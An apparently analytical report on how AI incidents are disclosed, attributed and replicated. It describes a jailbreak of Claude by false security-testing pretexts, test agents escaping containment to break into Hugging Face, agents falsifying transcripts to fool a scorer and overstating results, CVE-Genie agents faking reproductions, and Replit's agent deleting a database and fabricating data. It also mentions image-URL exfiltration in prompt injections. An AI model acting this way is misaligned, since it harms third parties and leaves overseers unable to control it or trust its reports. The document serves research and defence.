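In the second event, older laws may matter more than AI laws. If the stolen files contain personal data, the firm may have to notify a data protection authority in Europe or the affected people in the United States. Its notice might describe the stolen data without mentioning the assistant, so a researcher should search for the firm's name and the date as well as terms such as "prompt injection". If the assistant were part of a recruitment system, the theft of applicants' details might also count under Article 73 as a breach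 of fundamental rights duties.

Agents from several developers caused events like the third in 2026. The AI Act exempts tests that a company runs before it puts a model on the market, unless they are "testing in real world conditions". The Act's provisions on such testing deal with planned trials, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an agent that escapes from a supposedly isolated test. If the model is already on the market, the exemption does not apply, and the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches may apply.

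### AI incidents in securities filings

SEC filings are the only reports in the first table that anyone can read in full. Chincholikar and Chawla investigated how often AI incidents appear in them. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from 2019 to 2026, and linked 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company involved filed in the 12 months after each incident.

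| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies disclosed seven of the 307 incidents, either specifically or by reporting a related legal consequence. The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 194 of the 278 cases where it appeared, it matched either the technology or the harm, but not both.

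The seven disclosures mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Chincholikar and Chawla found no disclosures for the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

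The study covers AI incidents of all kinds, so it provides little evidence of how often companies disclose attacks. Chincholikar and Chawla classified filings by nine types of harm, none of which is a security breach. They took their incidents from a database that relies on the news, and they excluded private companies, such as OpenAI. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three quarters of the 307 incidents.

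The low figure does not show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the study period. Some companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or on investor calls, which the study did not cover. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious ones, but these numbers are too small to establish that severe incidents are more likely to appear in filings.

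The count of seven is also uncertain. A second person who classified the filings disagreed about all three legal-consequence cases, and Chincholikar and Chawla accept that the true number could be five. To check for missed disclosures, they read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents and found none. With a sample that small, they could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of incidents, or roughly 20 more. Even then, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

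A researcher who finds no filing about an attack should therefore not conclude that the attack did not happen. A filing that mentions an attack can be valuable because it may give dates, costs and related court cases, and because the company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the SEC should define material AI incidents. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. A clearer definition would probably lead companies to report more incidents in their filings, but the examples are mainly failures, so a prompt injection that quietly copied one customer's files might still not qualify.

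### Confidential and public reporting

The AI Act requires authorities to treat the information they obtain as confidential. When the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any fine. Outsiders may learn about an incident if it leads to such a decision, but probably long after it happened.

Confidentiality may make reports more candid, because a company can name its customers, include its system prompt and mention unconfirmed suspicions without helping competitors or people who might sue it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that fear of exposure has also hampered efforts to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

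Outsiders cannot check a confidential report. If an authority announces only that it received 40 reports in a year, readers cannot tell whether several concern the same event or how many involved an attacker. Totals from different years are also hard to compare. A rise from 40 to 80 could mean that attacks had doubled, or that companies had come to trust the authority and reported more of them. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields showing that incentives and confidential channels can strongly affect how many incidents people report.

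Published totals can also reveal more than an authority intends. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could submit carefully designed reports and combine them with the published figures to learn about a competitor's incident. Suppose an authority publishes a category only once it contains five reports. A company could submit four false ones, and if the category then appears, it learns that somebody else has reported an incident of that kind.

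The AI Incident Database argues for a shared record by comparing AI with aviation, where the industry made flying safer by learning from each failure. It acknowledges that AI failures are much more varied than aircraft accidents. This weakens the comparison, because a lesson from a hijacked mail assistant may not help a company that operates facial recognition. Still, a company can learn from another's incident only if somebody passes on the details. A regulator could do this without naming the company that was attacked, but it would need to understand the attack well enough to know who else is at risk.

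### Whether penalties discourage reporting

Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that rules on AI should aim for rapid disclosure. He fears that companies will hide vulnerabilities if they expect a report to bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. A company that discovers that its own agent has broken into a system might be the only party that knows, so it could avoid a penalty by staying silent.

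The AI Act gives vendors some reason for this fear. A national authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident, and these can include removing a dangerous product from the market. But the measures need not be severe, since authorities are to tell the Commission about each serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it".

Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents with product recalls. Manufacturers sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so they need incentives to disclose and correct them, and credible consequences if they do not. The comparison has limits, because a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently with new instructions or in a new environment. Parker's argument for consequences still applies, because without them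 a company that stays silent has an advantage over one that reports.

The two positions are compatible if the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The European aviation rules require people to report incidents and protect them from punishment when they do. But AI vendors may have more to lose from a report than an individual pilot or mechanic.

Voluntary reports could cover events below the legal thresholds, such as near misses and flaws that have harmed no one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider when design choices such as mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels are appropriate. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a US national database where companies could report incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate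 AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

A reasonable compromise would be for authorities to keep the full report confidential and publish a short entry for each incident. The entry could give the date, the type of system, the type of harm, and whether the authority had established that there was an attacker. If each entry had a permanent identifier, researchers could match it to news stories and avoid counting an incident twice. Because only a few companies develop frontier models, even a short entry might reveal which one was involved. The authority could delay publication in those cases, unless the company had already announced the incident.

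## Establishing who or what carried out an attack

A regulator can say whether an incident had an attacker only after someone works out who or what caused it. Security specialists call this attribution. In an ordinary break-in, it means finding the person or group responsible. When an AI system takes part, investigators also need to know which model or agent acted and how much it did without human direction.

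Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with the others. A hacker used Anthropic's Claude to attack several Mexican government agencies, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. Investigators know which model the hacker used, but not who the hacker is. Gambit Security suggested a link to a foreign government, but nobody has tied the attacks to a specific group.

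How much a person directed the attack is another separate question. A person who approves every step and a person who only sets a goal may use the same model and do the same damage. Defenders care about the difference because an attacker who needs few staff can attack many targets at once. A court might care because it has to decide what somebody intended.

### What each party's records can show

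| Records | Who was responsible | Which model or agent acted | How much a person directed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's account logs | The account and its connection details, which may be false | Reliable for the vendor's own models, silent on others | Prompts and their timing, but not work done elsewhere |
| Victim's network logs | Addresses, stolen credentials and tools to compare with earlier intrusions | Rarely more than signs of automation | Speed and working hours |
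| Outside researcher's traces | Targets, dates and resemblance to known activity | Resemblance only | Very little |

A vendor can see which account sent each request and how the model replied. The account may not show who used it, because people can sign up with false details or steal somebody else's login. The vendor also cannot see what the user did with other tools or other companies' models.

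Thousands of actions logged on a victim's systems within a few hours suggest automation, but not necessarily AI, because ordinary scripts are also fast. Code left behind can also mislead investigators, as when analysts mistook PromptLock, a university prototype, for criminals' ransomware.

Outside researchers work from what an intruder leaves in public, such as posts on a forum or requests in a web archive. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more websites where AI agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had taken unauthorised actions. The hedge is warranted because such traces show how an agent behaved but not whose account it ran on.

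### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group carried out its attack with AI, but this was also an attack on an AI system because the operators jailbroke Claude by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the intrusions as defensive tests.

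Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It then claimed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80–90% of the work. These three claims drew most of the attention.

The 13-page report states the Chinese connection as fact without giving reasons. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.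 Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these reasons, because other companies that track the same hackers could confirm it if they had the addresses, which Anthropic did not publish. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, since other countries' intelligence services are also interested in technology companies and government agencies. Working during office hours suggests a time zone at most, and a careful group could fake it.

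Some observers doubted that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group would have private models and that Anthropic was likely to notice misuse of its own. But she did not reject the attribution, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The choice of model is therefore weak evidence, because whether it counts for or against Chinese involvement depends on what the hackers wanted.

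Anthropic reports "roughly 30" targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but does not name them. It says that its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions". CyberScoop, however, opens its article by saying Anthropic claimed that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as breached. Anyone who copied that sentence into a database would overstate the number of breaches several times over.

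Anthropic could count the targets from its own logs, because the operators had to tell the system whom to attack. Claude's reports of success in those logs are weak evidence, because Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic does not explain how it validated the handful of successful break-ins it counted, and a statement from any of those victims would be better evidence.

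### Where the 80–90% comes from

Anthropic bases the percentage on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which Anthropic interprets as Claude analysing stolen material rather than explaining it to a person.

These observations show that no person was typing each request, but not how Anthropic arrived at 80–90%, and the company published no data from which anyone else could calculate the figure. Readers also cannot tell from a high request rate whether Claude was making decisions or following steps that the operators had programmed in advance.

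Two worked examples in the report suggest how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share would be about 86% to 99%. Anthropic's figure is lower, presumably because it measures something else or averages over other work.

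Anthropic also doesn't make clear what the percentage is a share of. It says Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical work" but estimates the human share as 10–20% of "total effort". Total effort should include building the software framework that divided the attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude. Klein called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human work. Including it would probably reduce Claude's share.

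People also made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. CyberScoop counts at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude, but told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". A model can do most of the work in an attack that people still control, so the percentage is a poor measure of how independently Claude acted.

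### What the critics wanted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. The Stack quotes a security specialist called djnn, who said such reports normally include domain names, file hashes, the addresses that attacks came from, the tools used and advice for possible victims. In the report, Anthropic named none of the open-source hacking tools it said the group had used.

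Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know where the model had failed and how often people had stepped in. She asked for prompts and code samples, which would also have helped outsiders judge the 80–90% claim.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would suppress open-source models. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models as powerful and the dangers as serious. Meta, a competitor that released open models, had an interest too. These interests don't determine whether the report is true, but they are reasons to want evidence that outsiders can check.

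Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to publish them. This partly answers Beaumont, because the recipients could search for the group in their own networks, and publishing the indicators might have helped the group avoid detection. But sharing them privately doesn't help a small company without such an agreement, or a researcher deciding whether to record the attribution as established.

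Another report from the same autumn shows that more openness was possible. On 8 October 2025 the cybersecurity company Volexity described a group it calls UTA0388, believed to have links to China, and published indicators. According to The Stack, Volexity had "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this, and based its judgment on the group's nonsensical decisions, fast pace and unusual variety of campaigns. Volexity gave readers more to check than Anthropic did, even though Anthropic could see the model's use in its own logs and Volexity had to infer it.

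Klein's interview added detail to Anthropic's account, but he works for Anthropic, so it is not independent corroboration. That would have to come from a target, a government, or a company that received the indicators. Other events make the method more plausible. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them, though they ran on later models than GTG-1002 used. These events support the claim that AI can do most of the work in an intrusion, but not the claims that it did so for GTG-1002 or that the group was Chinese.

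### Matching the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no outside attacker. The victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it, unlike in the GTG-1002 case.

Hugging Face described the break-in on 16 July 2026, before anyone had identified the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one that anybody could download. It had recorded more than 17,000 events, but they did not include the model's name.

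The investigators first tried to analyse these events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines. Running it there also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. Its technical report describes how it then discovered its own part in the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They found an outside account that the agents had used to store files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company again.

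Three details then linked the two investigations:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew the intruder had taken them.
- The name of an internal OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The storage account that OpenAI had found appeared there too.

These are all indicators of compromise, and they show that such indicators can help identify an attacker as well as defend against one. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because an outsider might have broken into OpenAI and attacked from there. OpenAI's records ruled that out by showing which test runs had used the storage account. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to identify the model, and OpenAI might not have recognised the victim without Hugging Face.

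*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a simpler account of the discovery, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference. Willison writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and was told they had already been revoked. The technical report is more cautious, saying that the credentials suggested a possible connection and that the server name and account strengthened it. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

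Hugging Face published a longer account on 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of this detail came from logs that the agents had left on a third party's server. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while it was stopping the intrusion and compared them with its own. OpenAI contributed to this account, so it is not wholly independent of OpenAI's own account. The disclosure of 16 July is wholly independent, because neither company knew at the time that OpenAI was involved.

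Other companies confirmed smaller parts of the story. JFrog makes the software that the agents exploited to reach the internet. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The security company Elastic used Hugging Face's published details to match each stage of the intrusion to detection rules in its own product. Elastic was advertising that product, but its customers could use the rules to look for similar activity. Beaumont and djnn had wanted Anthropic to publish enough detail to make this possible.

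### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes what they found and how OpenAI controlled their access.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR took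 no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI chose which transcripts to provide, so the investigators needed to know whether important ones were missing. The first set contained only about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outside investigators can use this test whenever a company selects the evidence, if they have a second set of records to compare it with.

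Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, wrongly believing that an automatic scorer would read them and penalise cheating. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

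Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on a company's permission will usually face this pressure, and readers can allow for it only if the investigators disclose it.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them, and that no person directed the break-in. OpenAI had set up the test and turned off safeguards that normally limit what the models will do, but it had instructed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its assigned target. Many agents were also following instructions from other agents, which gave them further tasks on the message board.

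Hugging Face could not have worked out the number of agents from its own logs. It described the intruder as "the agent" even in its detailed account of 27 July. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's description of the models changed. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, and an unnamed "pre-release model". A week later it said that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. In its August report, OpenAI said that this prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the prototype powered about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, although they cannot exclude a small contribution from other models. Someone who read only the first statement might have assumed that the public model had played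 an equal part.

The accounts of the motive differ more sharply. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Many of the agents were already confident that their assigned tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. Wijk and colleagues' explanation deserves more weight because it draws on the agents' messages and reasoning, which Hugging Face largely lacked. But they selected that material with the help of a model that made mistakes.

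Outsiders have verified less about the damage. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. OpenAI also reports that they downloaded four private code repositories. The accounts are compatible because the repositories belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the extent of the break-in or check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike.

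Identifying the agents does not settle who is legally to blame. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, an early internet program that also began as an experiment and escaped. A prosecutor would have to consider what people at OpenAI knew and intended, and the agents' transcripts provide little evidence of that.

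### The attempts against a Canadian archive

On 30 September 2026, the AI research group Transluce published evidence of failed hacking attempts against Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) relied on public records kept by other services, chiefly the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. The archive fetches web pages on request, and agents appear to have used this feature to reach sites indirectly. RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты* explains that the archive made these requests public by default, so outsiders could study them.

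The archive had recorded 899 requests to the agency's search service on 28 May and 9 June. Most were searches for information about divorces in Canada between 1905 and 1911, but 13 showed signs of attempted hacking. The service answered those 13 with an empty record page, and the Canadian government said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its systems. If the requests came from AI agents that were only looking for information, this was another case without an attacker.

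Transluce had previously attributed similar activity to OpenAI. It wrote that the new attempts were consistent with that activity but added, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*. In both cases, agents used Arquivo.pt, searched aggressively for obscure facts and probed for weaknesses. Another company's agents might behave the same way if they had similar training and faced similar obstacles.

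There are two further reasons to suspect OpenAI. Its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion says that its agents had found an unapproved route to the internet by 26 May, two days before the first Canadian requests. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 25 September that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. These facts show that OpenAI's agents could have made the requests, but not that they did.

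OpenAI told Reuters that it was reviewing "reports" of its models trying to access public information on Canadian government sites. It neither accepted nor denied responsibility. RTVI added in its headline that OpenAI might be behind the attack, although its article quotes Transluce's caution in full.

### A scale for attribution claims

A record of attacks needs to preserve this kind of uncertainty. One way is to label each claim by how far people outside the organisation that made it can check it.

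| Level | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Two parties with their own records support it, and details in those records match |
| Checked | An outsider has examined the original records and published the findings |
| Stated | Only the party that holds the records makes the claim |
| Suggested | The event resembles others whose source somebody has identified |
| Unknown | Nobody has published evidence that would answer the question |

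Each of the three questions needs its own label, because one case can reach different levels on different questions.

| Question | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Canadian archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Stated: a Chinese state-sponsored group | Confirmed: OpenAI ran the agents | Suggested: OpenAI |
| Which model or agent acted? | Stated: Claude | Checked: mostly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Suggested: AI agents, model unknown |
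| How much did it do without human direction? | Stated: 80–90% of the tactical work | Checked: no person directed the intrusion | Unknown |

Claims with the same label can differ in how likely they are to be true. All three claims about GTG-1002 are "stated", but the claim that the group used Claude is much safer than the other two, because Anthropic can recognise its own model and had little reason to invent misuse of it. The Chinese attribution depends on Anthropic's unpublished comparisons with other groups, and the percentage depends on a calculation that Anthropic has not explained. Anthropic's own description of its confidence in the attribution, which The Stack quotes as "high", also belongs in the record, but in a separate field because it gives readers no way to check the attribution.

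New evidence can move a claim up the scale. If one of the companies that received Anthropic's indicators published a match between them and a known Chinese group, the first claim about GTG-1002 would have independent support. The Canadian case might be easier to settle. If OpenAI still has its agents' transcripts from 28 May and 9 June, it can search them for requests to Arquivo.pt about divorces in Canada.

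## Reproducing a reported attack

Someone who cannot see a company's logs can still try to reproduce a reported attack, which is called replication. With ordinary software, one successful replication usually shows that a flaw exists. An attack on a language model may work once and then fail ten times in a row, so a success or a failure is harder to interpret.

### Why a true report may not reproduce

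One reason a reported attack may be hard to reproduce is that a language model's output is partly random. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, but Chawla and Koul (2026) point out in *Chronicle* that the model may still not repeat its output exactly. Agents are harder to reproduce because each step depends on the one before. An agent with a 95% chance of repeating each of ten steps has only about a 60% chance of repeating all ten. Its tools may also return different results because a web page or database has changed since the attack.

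The model may also have changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents, reports that the weights and routing of hosted models change without notice. A tester who chooses the same product name may therefore get a different model, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old one. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents they had collected for their ROGUE-AI project. They used current models, partly because few reports name the original.

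Missing details about the product can also make a replication fail. In four of the prompt injections that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the real product displayed images in the agent's replies. To display an image, the product requests it from a web address, and an attacker can get the model to put stolen data in that address. The data then leaves without anyone clicking anything. If a tester's copy of the product shows only text, no data will leave, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions every time.

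Finally, a reproduction may fail because the vendor has fixed the flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, or because the vendor's filters block the test. When Wang and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of their replications.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, lists what testers need to document so that others can repeat their work. Operators should log most of this anyway, but testers also need to record the model's settings and the contents of memory at the start. According to the review, testers should also distinguish between influencing a model, redirecting an agent and having a verified effect on a system. If a hidden instruction changes the wording of an email summary, the attacker has influenced the model. If the assistant then tries to send a contract to the attacker,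 the attacker has redirected it, but the contract is safe if the mail server refuses to send it. Without these distinctions, two testers could see the same result and disagree about whether the attack "worked".

### How many attempts are enough

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, chance of failing 15 times in a row.

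| Attempts | Chance of seeing no success if the attack works 10% of the time | Chance of seeing no success if it works 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 15 | 21% | 86% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% |

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a reported attack doesn't work. Even 30 attempts would usually miss an attack that works 1% of the time, and such an attack can still be useful to an attacker. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 AI assistants would expect it to work on about 100 of them.

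Making more attempts helps only when the earlier ones failed by chance. If the tester has left out a part of the product that the attack depends on, every attempt will fail for the same reason, so 300 failures will be no more informative than three.

### Replays, new decisions and controls

Testers can rebuild an event in several ways, depending on what they want to learn. The simplest is to replay what the agent did. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, records each model call, tool call and decision about what to do next in an agent's run. A developer can then replay the whole run, or replay part of it and run the rest with new code.

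One example is a trading agent that was supposed to trade about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle takes the model's original order from the recording and sends it to a new version of the trading tool that has a spending limit. If the new tool blocks the order, the limit would have prevented this mistake. The test doesn't show whether a model would place the same order again, because the order comes from the recording.

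Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents. One was an attack in which an injection changed the account for a payment. In all six, the tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. But they wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves, and used simulated models that always gave the same output. Chronicle also needs a recording, which outsiders rarely have.

Another tool, Squidbrake, reruns the commands from 12 publicly reported incidents to test whether its own rules would stop them, according to Wang and colleagues. This too tests a safeguard and does not test the model's decision.

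For flaws in ordinary software, testers can rebuild the program and attack it. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, automated this with a system of AI agents called CVE-Genie. Given a CVE entry, it downloads and sets up the vulnerable version of the program, then writes an attack and a separate script to check that the attack worked. They tried it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, with up to three runs each, and it reproduced 428 (51%) at an average cost of $2.77. Among CVEs in AI and machine-learning platforms, it reproduced 22 of 38.

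All 841 CVEs are vulnerabilities in software with public source code, so the 51% doesn't apply to hosted products such as Copilot.

To measure the effect of missing information, Ullah and colleagues also took 15 CVEs that their system could reproduce reliably and removed parts of the public record. The system reproduced 11 without the security advisory, 10 without the vendor's code changes, and 9 from the short description alone. A vague entry therefore makes replication harder, but it can still succeed if the tester has the source code.

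AI agents that build replications can also cheat. When CVE-Genie's agents could not get a program to run, they sometimes wrote a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. Other agents in the system review the work for such shortcuts. When Ullah and colleagues removed these reviewers, correct reproductions fell from 15 to 8, and the system accepted more false ones.

Unlike software exploits, most attacks on agents depend on a model's choice, so the tester has to put a model in the same situation and let it choose again. Wang and colleagues cite a company, Gensee, that did this with a live agent for part of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

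An agent that deletes a file after reading a malicious email might have deleted it anyway. A matched control, which is a copy of the replication that lacks only the suspected cause, can show whether the email caused the deletion. In a prompt injection, for example, the control replaces the attacker's instructions with harmless text of the same length.

| Method | Question it can answer | Example |
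|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded or reported actions | Would a new safeguard have stopped them? | Chronicle, Squidbrake |
| Attack a rebuilt program | Does the software have the flaw? | CVE-Genie |
| Let a model decide again | Can a model still make this mistake? | Gensee |
| Let a model decide again, with a matched control | Does the suspected cause make the harm more likely? | ROGUE-AI |

### The Replit deletion as an experiment

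Wang and colleagues explain their method with an incident that involved no attacker, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database. The customer was SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for entrepreneurs. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July 2025 and links to five press articles. According to its description, the agent reportedly deleted the live database despite Lemkin's instructions, produced fake data and test results, and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion.

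The headline of the AI Incident Database's *Report 5577*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, quotes the agent as saying it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment". A model can produce a sentence that sounds like a confession whatever the real cause was. The agent's false claim about undoing the deletion is a good reason not to rely on its account.

Wang and colleagues treat the report as a claim about cause and effect. They break the claim into five parts:

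- **Task:** fix a broken search in a demonstration application.
- **Environment:** a code repository that nobody is supposed to change.
- **Hazard:** the application's tests use the same database as the live site.
- **Action:** the agent runs the tests to check its repair.
- **Harm:** the live database loses its records.

They then built two versions of this environment, both with invented data and no internet connection. In the incident version, running the tests erases 1,206 records from the live database. The control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database, so running them does no damage.

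After each session, a program checks whether the records are still there. The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard present) − P(harm, with the hazard removed)

A positive difference means the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model. Wang and colleagues estimate the two probabilities from the share of sessions that ended in harm.

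Across five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the agents erased the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

A difference between two small groups can arise by chance, so Wang and colleagues apply Fisher's exact test. Suppose that harm occurred in 7 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 15 control sessions. If the hazard made no difference, any 7 of the 30 sessions would be equally likely to be the harmful ones. The probability that all seven would be in the incident group is 6,435 in 2,035,800, or about 0.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

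With only 15 sessions in each group, three harmful sessions against none would give a probability of 11%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. An attack that works 10% of the time would cause harm in only one or two of 15 sessions on average, so the test would rarely confirm it. Wang and colleagues also adjust their results for the number of tests they ran, since some of 100 tests would fall below 5% by chance.

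If no session causes harm, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval shows how high the true harm rate could still be. For n sessions, this limit is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84), or about 20% for 15 sessions and 11% for 30. "Not reproduced" therefore means that the harm rate is probably below 20% or 11%, depending on the number of sessions, but it could still be well above zero.

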